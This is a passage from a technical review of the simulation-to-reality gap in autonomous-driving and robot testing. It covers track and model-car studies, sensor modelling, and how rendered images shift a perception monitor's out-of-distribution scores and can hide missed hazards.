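Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the unsafe cases and 93.3% of the safe ones had the same outcome on the track as in simulation. These percentages count individual runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15), not cases. Both unsafe cases violated the requirement at least once on the track, as did one of the five safe cases. The unsafe cases were run only eight times in total, so even if those runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their violation rate would extend from 24% to 91%.

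The study also repeated on the track some cases that were safe in simulation, and found one failure that simulation had missed. In simulation, the car in that case stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two clearly safe cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs. The case's robustness value did not indicate a problem, but nearby cases in the parameter space were unsafe. This suggests that testers should choose track tests by the results of neighbouring cases as well as by each case's own margin.

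One hidden failure in 15 runs could still mean many hidden failures overall, because safe cases outnumbered unsafe ones in simulation by about 1,268 to 26. If five-eighths of the unsafe cases are real failures, the simulation found about 16. It would have missed just as many if only 1.3% of the safe cases failed on the track. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 230 randomly chosen safe cases without a failure, or more than nine days on the track at 25 runs a day.

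### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Results for the same case could vary widely between track runs. In one case that was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 4.8 metres, the real car's minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Starting the dummy by hand probably caused part of this variation.

To allow for such differences, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the trajectories with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in position or timing. This deviation averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds between the real and simulated car, and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They conclude that the simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but not to derive guarantees for the real car. Deviations of this size could also make an alarm timely in one setting and late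 in the other.

Several differences could explain the gap. Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the team had to shift the starting position slightly. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The simulated laser scanner could produce fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. The study does not measure how much each difference contributed. Repeated simulations also differed from one another. LGSVL is deterministic, so some of that variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

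Fremont and colleagues also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs and attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only one run, which was also the only one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, involved a perception failure, with Apollo not detecting the dummy for at least a second.

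That collision is therefore the only clear hazard in the 23 track runs, in the sense used for perception monitors. The corresponding simulated run was also unsafe, but the study gives causes only for the track runs. The simulated car may have come too close because of bad planning rather than a perception error, so the matching outcome does not show that a perception monitor would have faced the same hazard in both settings.

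### A model car under disturbed images

Model cars make it practical to repeat many more cases. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, an open-source vehicle at one-sixteenth scale, on an 11-metre indoor track and in a matching simulator. Three neural networks each steered the car along the lane using camera images. As it drove, a program disturbed these images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog or changed brightness, each at five strengths. The car drove one lap on the track and one in the simulator for each of the 285 combinations of network, disturbance and strength.

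The severity of the outcome was the same in 58% of the combinations. It was worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The published counts also allow an approximate comparison of laps with and without a failure, meaning that the car left the track at least briefly:

| | No failure on the real car | Failure on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Failure in simulation | 18 | 181 |

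The split is approximate because the paper's tables disagree by one or two laps for each network.

The real car failed in 29% of the laps that the simulated car had completed (top row). A team that repeated only the simulated failures would miss these 25 failures, which make up 12% of all failures on the real car. It would see only that 91% of the simulated failures recurred (bottom row), and might conclude that the simulator was reliable. The share of missed failures could be much larger in ordinary driving, where most simulated runs are safe.

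Simulation missed failures particularly often under changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. With these disturbances, the network DAVE-2 completed 7 of 15 laps without a failure in simulation but only 1 of 15 on the real car. By contrast, adversarial patterns, which an algorithm designs to push the car off course, were less harmful on the real car than in simulation in 16 of 36 combinations, and never more harmful. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens such patterns.

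Some of the disagreement may come from the study's design rather than the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained one version of each network on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the real car. They also drove each combination only once per setting, so systematic differences cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation between laps.

Stocco and colleagues also recorded the networks' uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout. Among the 86 laps without a failure in simulation, they selected the 42 whose uncertainty was above the median of all simulated laps. These included 21 of the 25 hidden failures, so a team could halve its real tests and still find most of them. They put the loss at 5%, which matches the four missed failures as a share of all 86 laps, but those four are 16% of the hidden failures.

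The uncertainty values were higher on the real car than in simulation, by a negligible amount for one network and a large amount for another. An alarm threshold set in simulation would therefore raise more alarms on the real car, and how many more would depend on the network.

### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same kind of model car to find out which part of the simulation causes the disagreement. They compared four settings:

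- Pure simulation, in which both the car and its sensor data are simulated.
- A real car with simulated sensors. The car drives on a real floor while cameras around the room track its position, and the simulator generates the sensor data for that position.
- Mixed reality, in which the real car uses its own sensors and a program inserts virtual obstacles into their data.
- Fully real runs with real obstacles.

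They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. Unlike in the 2021 study, the camera network was trained only on real images, and the same version drove in every setting.

Both systems completed every run on a simple course with obstacles on straight sections. The harder tests had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, or took place in a room that the camera network had not seen in training. The table shows the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

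| Setting | Camera network, obstacles at a bend | Depth-sensor system, obstacles at a bend | Camera network, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensors | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Fully real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced five spurious failures of the camera network at the bend, but missed all three of the network's failures in the new room. It also missed all four failures of the depth-sensor system. Because the type of error varied with the driving system and the scene, testers can't correct for it by assuming that simulation is generally too strict or too lenient.

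### Why perception mattered more than actuation

Given the same steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs at the bend. It completed all five with real camera images and virtual obstacles, so the failures were caused by the simulated images rather than the simulated steering.

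In a second test of the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues isolated the effect of perception by bypassing the sensor and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality. The distance between the simulated and real trajectories fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The true positions came from the tracking cameras, so the researchers could apply this check to real failures as well as simulated ones.

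The failures sometimes differed even when the failure rates were similar. With simulated sensors, the depth-sensor system hit a different obstacle than in the fully real runs and left the lane elsewhere. In mixed reality, it hit an obstacle at the same place as in the real runs but left the lane at slightly different points.

These results come from a small, slow car in two rooms, with at most eight runs per combination. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that their simulator's images are not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. Actuation could matter more for a monitor on a full-size car, because the alarm deadline depends on the braking distance. In their braking test, the simulated car stopped in about 10% less distance than the real one, although the measurements varied by more than that. If a real car needed 14 metres to stop and its simulated version only 12.5, an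 alarm at 13 metres would count as timely in simulation but come too late on the road.

### The Renault Mégane supervisor

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a monitoring system, called a supervisor, in simulation and then on a real Renault Mégane. The supervisor is a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and responses. A program generates the tree from the carmaker's safety analysis, which lists possible faults, the hazards they can cause and the required response. One check detects whether the car is exceeding the speed limit or its planned speed, and another whether it has strayed from its planned path. If a check finds a hazard, the supervisor starts the corresponding response, such as emergency braking.

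Conejo and colleagues induced faults one at a time in 47 tests and several at once in 33. They call this falsification, but they chose the faults by hand and did not use a search algorithm. On the real car, the supervisor identified the correct fault in 94% of the tests on average, ranging from 86% to 100% across the seven fault types. In normal driving, it reported a fault 2% of the time.

A detection counted as missed if it came more than 0.5 seconds late. The average delays were between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in half a second and about 2 metres in 0.15 seconds. The limit is the same in every situation, so a detection after 0.4 seconds counts as a success even if the car no longer has room to stop.

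In most of its errors, the supervisor reported the wrong fault, possibly one that calls for a different response. It mistook only one of the seven fault types for normal driving, in 6% of cases. It can identify only one fault at a time, so it may miss a second one that occurs simultaneously.

The paper gives detection rates only for the real car. It describes the simulated tests as a preliminary step and does not report their results, so readers cannot tell whether the supervisor missed the same faults in both settings. Early tests of the autonomous mode also produced many false alarms. Whenever the software lowered the planned speed, for example before a sharp bend, the car briefly exceeded the new speed. Conejo and colleagues solved this by adjusting how long a deviation may last. They do not say whether these false alarms also appeared in simulation, which would have helped show how much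 the simulation differed from the real car.

### How far its faults resemble perception failures

The faults in the Renault tests affected how well the car followed its plan. In one test, the researchers injected a constant steering command, and the car drifted from its planned path. When the deviation exceeded the tolerance, the supervisor braked, and the car stopped about a second later. The supervisor could detect the fault because the planned path was still correct and the car's position showed the deviation.

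When a detector misses a pedestrian, the plan itself is wrong, and a car that follows it perfectly still passes the speed and path checks. The resemblance is closer when a perception error makes the vehicle drift, as with the taxiing aircraft, but the supervisor would then need a position that does not come from the faulty perception component.

The timing also differs. Conejo and colleagues note that a slowly developing fault takes longer to detect in the steering test, because the car has to leave its permitted range first. But missing a pedestrian is dangerous before the car's movement deviates at all. The 94% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many perception hazards a monitor would catch on the same car.

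### Monitors on real robots

No published study appears to have tested the same perception monitor on matched hazards in simulation and on a real vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that researchers have assessed many leading monitors only in simulators, and they name work by Ayerdi and others and by Huang and others as early steps beyond simulator-only testing. More recent tests in both settings come from robotics, but they don't use matched cases either.

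*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for robot arms that perform several tasks in a row. The monitor estimates from camera images how far a task has progressed and raises an alarm when progress stops. In simulation, it detected 95% of the stalls with 7% false alarms. Wagh and colleagues then used it unchanged on a real arm, where it worked only weakly. They attribute this to the external camera, which did not show enough of what the gripper was doing. But the real arm also used a different control network, so the drop in performance does not measure the reality gap alone.

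*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a robot monitor that detected 11 of 12 failures (92%) in simulation and 15 of 18 (83%) on a real robot, without triggering any unnecessary recoveries. The simulated robot sorted tools while the real one packed reels, so the difference in detection rates could come from the tasks, the reality gap or chance.

In both studies, a monitor performed worse on the real robot than in simulation, so a miss rate from simulation may not hold on a vehicle. Because the simulated and real cases were not matched, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from simulation.

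### How to look for hidden misses

A paired test of a perception monitor would have to repeat simulated misses, caught hazards and safe runs on a real vehicle. Hazards caught in simulation are especially important because they can hide real misses. The monitor may have reacted to something that only the simulator draws, or its alarm may have come in time only because the simulated car brakes better than the real one. Safe runs matter because the detector may fail to recognise a real pedestrian even though it recognised the simulated one.

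The testers would draw cases at random from each group and run them on the track, recording the alarms but not acting on them. Because they could not rerun a case exactly, they would have to calculate the alarm deadline from the measured speed, distance and braking performance. If 40 randomly chosen caught hazards produced no miss on the track, the 95% upper bound on the rate of hidden misses in that group would be 7.2%. Repeating one case 40 times would not give this bound, because it would test the monitor only on that case.

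Real runs can also guide the search for further failures. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) presents a method that starts from simulated failures and uses a limited number of runs on the real system to update a statistical model of where the system fails. In two examples, the method discovered failures with an accuracy of 89% and 100%, compared with 11% and 36% for a predictor based only on simulation. Estimating how many misses do not appear in simulation would still require separate random runs.

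Mixed reality would make the dangerous runs safer. A real car could drive on an empty track while a program inserts a virtual pedestrian into its camera images, so the testers could let a run continue after a missed hazard without destroying a dummy. They could also get the pedestrian's exact position from the program. The background, the light and the camera noise would be real, which is probably why mixed reality reproduced the model car's failures so well. But the testers could no longer choose the weather freely, and the pedestrian would still be a rendered object.

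## How rendered images and sensor models distort what a monitor reports

An ordinary simulation renders the whole image, whereas mixed reality places one rendered object in a real image. Rendering the whole image causes more problems for a perception monitor than for the detector it checks, because the detector only has to find the pedestrian, while many monitors measure how far an image differs from real training photographs. Such a monitor may raise an alarm merely because the image is rendered. The test then counts the hazard as caught, even though the same monitor would raise no alarm on the road.

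### How simulators produce sensor data

A driving simulator draws camera images much as a video game does. It stores the scene as textured surfaces, finds which surface is visible at each pixel, and calculates how much light that surface reflects towards the camera. In a real camera, the lens also bends straight lines, darkens the corners of the image and scatters light from a low sun across it. The sensor adds noise, and the exposure takes a moment to adjust when the car leaves a tunnel.

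Image noise depends on how much light each pixel collects. A count of $N$ photons varies randomly by about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 1% for a bright pixel with 10,000 photons and 10% for a dark one with 100. A simulator that adds equal noise everywhere therefore gets night scenes wrong, and one that adds no noise produces images cleaner than a real camera's. Game engines can add lens flare and grain, but usually as visual effects rather than as a model of a particular camera.

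A laser scanner, or lidar, measures how long a pulse of light takes to return. The simplest simulated version follows a straight ray to the nearest surface and reports the distance. In reality, the returning pulse must also be strong enough to register. For a surface that fills the beam, its power is proportional to

$$
\frac{\rho}{R^2}\, e^{-2\alpha R},
$$

where $\rho$ is the surface's reflectivity, $R$ its distance and $\alpha$ the loss per metre in the air. In fog with a visibility of roughly 150 to 200 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.02. At 50 metres, the fog then leaves only 14% of the signal, and a dark car may vanish while a white one remains. Droplets and spray near the sensor also send back pulses of their own. Deleting points at random, a common shortcut, reproduces neither effect.

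Radar signals can reach an object by several paths. Suppose a car drives 30 metres ahead of the radar vehicle, and a metal barrier runs 3 metres to the side of both. Part of the signal bounces off the barrier on its way to the car ahead and again on its way back, travelling 30.6 metres each way. The radar then reports a second car, apparently 3 metres behind the barrier. A simulated radar that follows only direct rays never produces such ghosts.

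These omissions affect monitors that compare two sensors. Without radar ghosts, a check of radar against camera raises fewer false alarms in simulation than on the road. Missing spray can prevent the simulation from exposing a missed hazard. If real spray hides a car from both the camera and the lidar, both show an empty lane and the monitor raises no alarm. If the simulator draws the spray only in the camera image, the lidar still shows the car, and the disagreement triggers an alarm.

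*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) maps 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap. Only 28 model the physics of sensors, and half of those model lidar alone. The lidar models cover effects such as signal loss in bad weather, reflectivity and missing points, and their developers fit or check them against real measurements. Six studies model cameras and five model radar. Three studies expose real sensors or vehicles to artificial rain, fog or spray in test chambers. These tests would be a good source of data for sensor models.

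### When the score reacts to the rendering

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) distinguishes two reasons an input can be out of distribution. In a covariate shift, the input looks unusual, for example because of its style. In a semantic shift, it shows something new, such as an unknown kind of object. Rendering an ordinary street causes a covariate shift. A monitor designed to detect such shifts is therefore working correctly when it flags the image, but its alarm is not evidence of danger on the road.

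Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, show how large the effect can be. Their monitor calculates 12 properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and signal-to-noise ratio. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, learns how these properties are distributed in BDD100k, a set of 100,000 real driving images from the United States. The flow $\eta$ maps the properties $\Phi(x)$ of an image $x$ to a standard bell curve in $d = 12$ dimensions, and the image's score is the log-likelihood

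$$
L(x) = \log\left|\det \nabla \eta(\Phi(x))\right| - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \eta(\Phi(x))\rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .
$$

The first term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space at that point. The second term falls as the image lands further from the centre of the bell curve. A low $L$ means the image's properties are rare in the training data.

Kees and colleagues scored 100 random images from each of three sets. New images from BDD100k, an American dataset, scored high. Real images from Europe had a wider spread, but many scored like the BDD100k images. Scores for images from the CARLA simulator were clearly separate, with minimal overlap. The three sets show different scenes, so content may account for part of the gap, but the European images also differed in content and their scores still overlapped far more with the BDD100k scores.

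How strongly a monitor reacts to rendering probably depends on the features it uses. With the 12 properties, the flow detected darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter, but it detected none of them reliably when Kees and colleagues replaced the properties with features from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. A monitor that ignores such fine detail might behave more similarly in simulation and reality, but it would also miss a dirty lens.

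The monitor in this study does not trigger a fallback. It changes the detector's confidence threshold, the value below which the system discards a detected object:

$$
\mathrm{conf}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\bigl(\alpha(L(x)-\tau)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}.
$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the threshold changes, and $\tau$ is roughly the median score of the training images. A typical real image therefore gets a threshold of 0.5. If rendering lowers $L$ so that $\alpha(L-\tau) = -1$, the threshold drops to 0.12. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 would then count in the rendered image but not in the real one, so the simulated car would brake where a real car running the same software might not.

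### How a shift in the score hides a miss

In an invented example, a monitor has a fixed alarm threshold. Real images of normal driving have an average OOD score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The engineers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, which for a bell curve is 0.382. Rendering adds 0.12 to every score. A hazard, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector, adds 0.03.

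| Images | Average score, real | Frames with an alarm, real | Average score, rendered | Frames with an alarm, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30 | 5% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Hazardous | 0.33 | 15% | 0.45 | 91% |

The monitor appears to catch nine in ten hazardous frames in simulation but would catch fewer than one in six on the road. A search with the objective $g$ would not reveal this gap, because rendered images rarely score below the threshold.

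An alarm on 78% of normal frames would make a tester suspicious, but a smaller shift is harder to spot. If rendering added only 0.04, the monitor would flag 20% of normal frames, which might pass for overcaution. It would also flag 41% of hazardous frames, still well over twice the real rate.

Measures that don't use a threshold can hide the shift completely. Given one normal and one hazardous image, this monitor scores the hazardous one higher 66% of the time, whether both images are real or both are rendered. A tester who compared only this figure would conclude that simulation matched reality.

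The obvious fix is to set a new threshold using rendered images. Engineers often choose thresholds from a small sample. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that fits a monitor to normal images, then uses a few normal and a few unusual ones to set the threshold. In the example, the 95th percentile of the monitor's scores on rendered normal images is 0.502. At that threshold, the monitor flags 15% of rendered hazardous frames, the same share as on the road.

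This works only because rendering adds the same amount to the scores of normal and hazardous scenes. Let $\Delta_n$ be the average difference between rendered and real scores for normal scenes, and $\Delta_h$ the average difference for hazardous ones. If the scores also have the same spread for rendered and real images, the new threshold gives the right alarm rate when $\Delta_h = \Delta_n$.

The two might differ in either direction. The simulator may render glare less realistically than it renders an ordinary street. If $\Delta_h$ were 0.19, the rendered hazards would have an average score of 0.52 and the monitor would flag 64% of them, so simulation would again hide the misses. Fog could have the opposite effect, because it covers the artificial-looking textures that raise the score. If $\Delta_h$ were 0.09, the monitor would flag only 5% of the rendered hazards, and simulation would exaggerate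 the misses.

Measuring the two differences requires pairs of real and rendered images that show the same scene from the same position. Suppose a tester has 100 independent pairs of each kind, and the differences within each kind have a standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% margin on $\Delta_h - \Delta_n$ is then about 0.011. An alarm rate of 15% in simulation would correspond to a real rate between roughly 10% and 21%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

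Published OOD scores for such pairs are hard to find. The model-car tests by Stocco and colleagues came close, but their uncertainty values shifted in the opposite direction to the scores in the example. Each network was trained on images of the setting in which it drove, so simulated images were in distribution for the network driving the simulated car.

Training the monitor on simulated images removes the shift between real and simulated data, but it also produces a different monitor from the one on the vehicle. Editing real recordings avoids the need to retrain. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) describes a test set made by rendering rain and fog over normal driving sequences and darkening normal images. The background stays the same, so any change in the monitor's score comes from the edit. But the rain and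 fog are still synthetic, and real rain also wets the road and the lens.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Another approach replaces the hand-built scene with one learned from a real drive. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that learns from recorded images of a place to render it from new positions. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) builds a closed-loop simulator on this method. At each step, the simulator renders the camera images, a driving network plans a path, and a simple vehicle model moves the car along it.

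The scenarios came from 14 recordings in nuScenes, a public set of urban drives. In each, one of the recorded vehicles was moved into the car's way. It stood in the lane, came towards the car or crossed from the side, so that a collision would follow in about four seconds. Each scenario ran 100 times with small random changes.

To measure the gap, Ljungbergh and colleagues gave two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, the original recordings and rendered copies of them. Unlike the comparison of BDD100k with CARLA, these images show the same scenes:

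| Measure | UniAD, recorded | UniAD, rendered | VAD, recorded | VAD, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (higher is better) | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.449 | 0.413 |
| Average distance from the human driver's path, over 3 seconds | 1.16 m | 1.24 m | 1.01 m | 1.16 m |
| Planned paths that collide within 3 seconds | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.08% |

UniAD detected objects equally well in both versions, while VAD's detection score fell by 8%. Ljungbergh and colleagues consider both results acceptable. They left pedestrians out of the comparison because their renderer can't handle bodies that change shape. They also did not measure OOD scores. A detector can find the same cars in two images even if the images differ enough in noise and sharpness to trigger a monitor.

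The reconstructions are also least accurate just before a collision, when accuracy matters most for testing a monitor. The images contain visible errors when an object is very close or when the car moves far from the recorded path, as it may when it swerves. These errors could raise the OOD score shortly before a collision, making $\Delta_h$ larger than $\Delta_n$. The monitor might then raise its alarm in time because of the rendering errors.

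Such errors may explain why, in the frontal scenarios, UniAD detected the oncoming vehicle 97% of the time at 15 to 25 metres but only 83% at 5 to 15 metres. VAD's detection rate hardly dropped, so the cause could also be UniAD itself.

Most of the crashes in these tests were planning failures, not perception failures. In its basic form, UniAD hit the stationary vehicle in 88% of runs. Under a simple rule that braked for any object UniAD detected ahead, collisions occurred in only 10%. UniAD usually detected the vehicle but still planned a path into it, so a perception monitor that raised no alarm in those runs would not have missed a perception failure.

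Reconstruction makes each scene more realistic but reduces the range of scenes. One recording can yield hundreds of variations in the position and speed of other vehicles, but the light, weather and street stay as the camera recorded them. Testing a monitor against a low sun therefore requires a recording of a drive into one. The 2024 renderer also could not draw rain accurately. A tester can use this method to examine a known kind of hazard closely, but not to search for an unknown one across all conditions.

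Newer systems generate more of the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a world model announced by Waymo that generates data for several sensors together and lets the user control the scene. They warn in their mapping that a learned simulator can match its recordings and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. They call for tests of new viewpoints, other road users' reactions and agreement between sensors. Agreement between sensors is directly relevant to monitors that compare a camera with a lidar.

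### Translating rendered images into realistic ones

A generative model can change the style of a rendered image without rebuilding the scene. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network alters the image while a second learns to distinguish the result from real photographs, and training them against each other improves both. A diffusion model starts from noise, or from a partly noisy version of the image, and removes the noise step by step until a realistic picture remains. In the mapping study, 12 of the 235 studies use GANs and 14 use diffusion models to reduce the gap between simulated and real data. The GANs mostly alter camera images for detectors, though one adapts simulated lidar data.

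In principle, translation preserves the simulator's wide range of scenes. A tester can still choose the sun's height and the pedestrian's path, and can still run closed-loop tests if the translation model is fast enough. But the model can produce only the styles it has learned. If the real photographs it was trained on include no heavy spray, it has no example of what spray should look like.

A translator trained on ordinary photographs can also mislead a monitor, because it makes images look more ordinary. It may sharpen a pedestrian who should be almost invisible, thin out the fog or turn a strange obstacle into a familiar one. This makes the hazard easier for the detector and lowers the monitor's OOD score. If the detector still fails, the lower score could cause the monitor to miss a failure that it would catch on the road.

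The usual measures of image quality would hardly register this. In the mapping, 18 studies use measures such as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of many real and many generated images:

$$
\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).
$$

The $\mu$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and the $\Sigma$ describe how the features vary. If 1% of the images contain a hazard and the translator shifts one feature in those images by 0.1, that feature's average over the whole set moves by only 0.001. The score can therefore be excellent even if the translator gets every hazardous image wrong.

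Paired images would show the error because the tester could compare the monitor's scores separately for normal and hazardous scenes. A good average over the whole set would not rule the error out.

A more limited method keeps the real photograph and inserts only the unusual object. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports on detectors trained on such images and tested on real photographs of unusual objects. The quality of the labels on the inserted objects mattered more than their number. The method can place any object in a recorded street, but still photographs do not allow a closed-loop test, so it tests whether the monitor reacts but not whether it reacts in time.

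### Agreement among several simulators

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, which runs each test in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads where the car leaves its lane in both simulators and the two results are similar. A third simulator then reruns the failures, and only those that occur in all three count as valid.

The experiments covered three lane-keeping systems and the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator and 65% for two separate searches that exchanged their failures afterwards. These averages understate the effect of simulator choice. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one lane-keeping system but only 25% for another.

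The second system, TCP, also illustrates the problem of unfamiliar rendering. Its original version was trained in CARLA and failed consistently in the other two simulators, so the researchers retrained it on images from all three before testing it. This was reasonable for comparing search methods, but a monitor for the original network would probably have needed retraining too.

All three simulators render their images, so they can share an error, and agreement between them does not protect against it. Suppose each adds 0.12 to the OOD score in the earlier example, with the original threshold. Each would then show a miss in 9% of hazardous frames. If these misses were independent and a tester kept only those that occur in all three simulators, 0.07% of hazardous frames would remain, while the real monitor would miss 85% of hazardous frames.

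It is therefore safer to treat a missed hazard in any simulator as a candidate and use agreement between simulators only to decide which candidates to examine first. In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise conclude that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests.

The method also narrows coverage, because every simulator must be able to run the same scene. MultiSim's tests varied only the shape of the road, with up to two lanes and a few bends. Adding rain, glare or a pedestrian would require a matching version in each simulator.

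### Combining cheap and detailed simulators

Rendering realistic sensor data takes time, so a search can cover more scenes if it renders only some of them. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a detailed simulator with one that simplifies vehicle motion and, in the emergency-braking test, gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles. The simplified simulator ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast. A classifier predicts from the scene's parameters whether both simulators would give the same test result. If it predicts agreement with sufficient confidence, the scene runs in the simplified simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

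Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, in three scenarios. They first ran 592 scenes in both kinds of simulator. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, almost always because both runs were safe. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenes.

The paper's text says that the less detailed simulators missed failures more often than they produced false ones, but its published error rates imply the opposite. On either reading, the less detailed simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed simulators found.

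Despite this, the combination found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, with 31% fewer detailed runs. All these failures also occurred in the detailed simulator.

Most of the gain in Sorokin and colleagues' method probably came from adding a second simulator that takes less compute, although they attribute it to learning to predict where detailed runs are worthwhile. For FrenetiX, the complete method averaged 43.8 failures per search, 22% more than when the simulator was chosen at random. Random choice therefore found about 36, compared with 16.2 for the detailed simulator alone.

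Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenes that had passed in the simpler simulator and had never been run in the detailed one. In the detailed simulator, 20% of the sampled emergency-braking scenes failed, as did 16% of those for FrenetiX. A team that counted every pass in the simpler simulator as safe would therefore miss many failures, even before accounting for differences between the detailed simulator and a real car.

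A simulator that supplies true positions produces no image for a perception monitor to assess, so its runs cannot reveal a hazard that the monitor misses. The same limitation applies to official tests that bypass perception. According to the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, permits idealised perception.

A simulator that takes little compute could still narrow the search. A tester could delete the pedestrian from the controller's input for a second or two, find the scenes in which this causes a crash, and render only those. The detailed simulator would then show whether perception really fails there and whether the alarm comes in time. This would cover more positions and speeds, but coverage of light and weather would still depend on the number of rendered runs.

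### What reality-gap studies measure

Each of these remedies improves some part of the simulation, but a better image does not necessarily give a better verdict on the monitor. Better rendering changes the verdict only if it changes the monitor's score, the new score moves or removes an alarm, and the alarm affects the outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a similar chain for driving systems in general, in which a difference in the sensor data may change how the car drives, and this may change whether it passes the test. They add that better image quality can leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is close to its braking limit.

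Few studies measure several parts of this chain. The mapping groups the measures into four main families:

| What the study measures | Studies, out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies, or 26%, report measures from at least two of these families. Nine of these cover three families, and three cover all four. Even these studies may not have traced how the sensor data affected the verdict, since a study can report image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. The mapping has no category specifically for a monitor's alarms.

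The mapping includes only English-language, peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out industrial reports and many recent preprints. Manufacturers may have better data on their own sensors. Of the studies it covers, 80% released no code, data or other material, which makes it hard for others to add the missing measurements.

Much of the necessary equipment already exists, as 132 of the studies compare simulation directly with reality in some form. Where such a study has recorded matching camera images, its researchers could run a monitor on both the real and simulated images and publish both sets of scores. They could then estimate $\Delta_n$ and, if the recordings include perception failures, $\Delta_h$, without more track testing.
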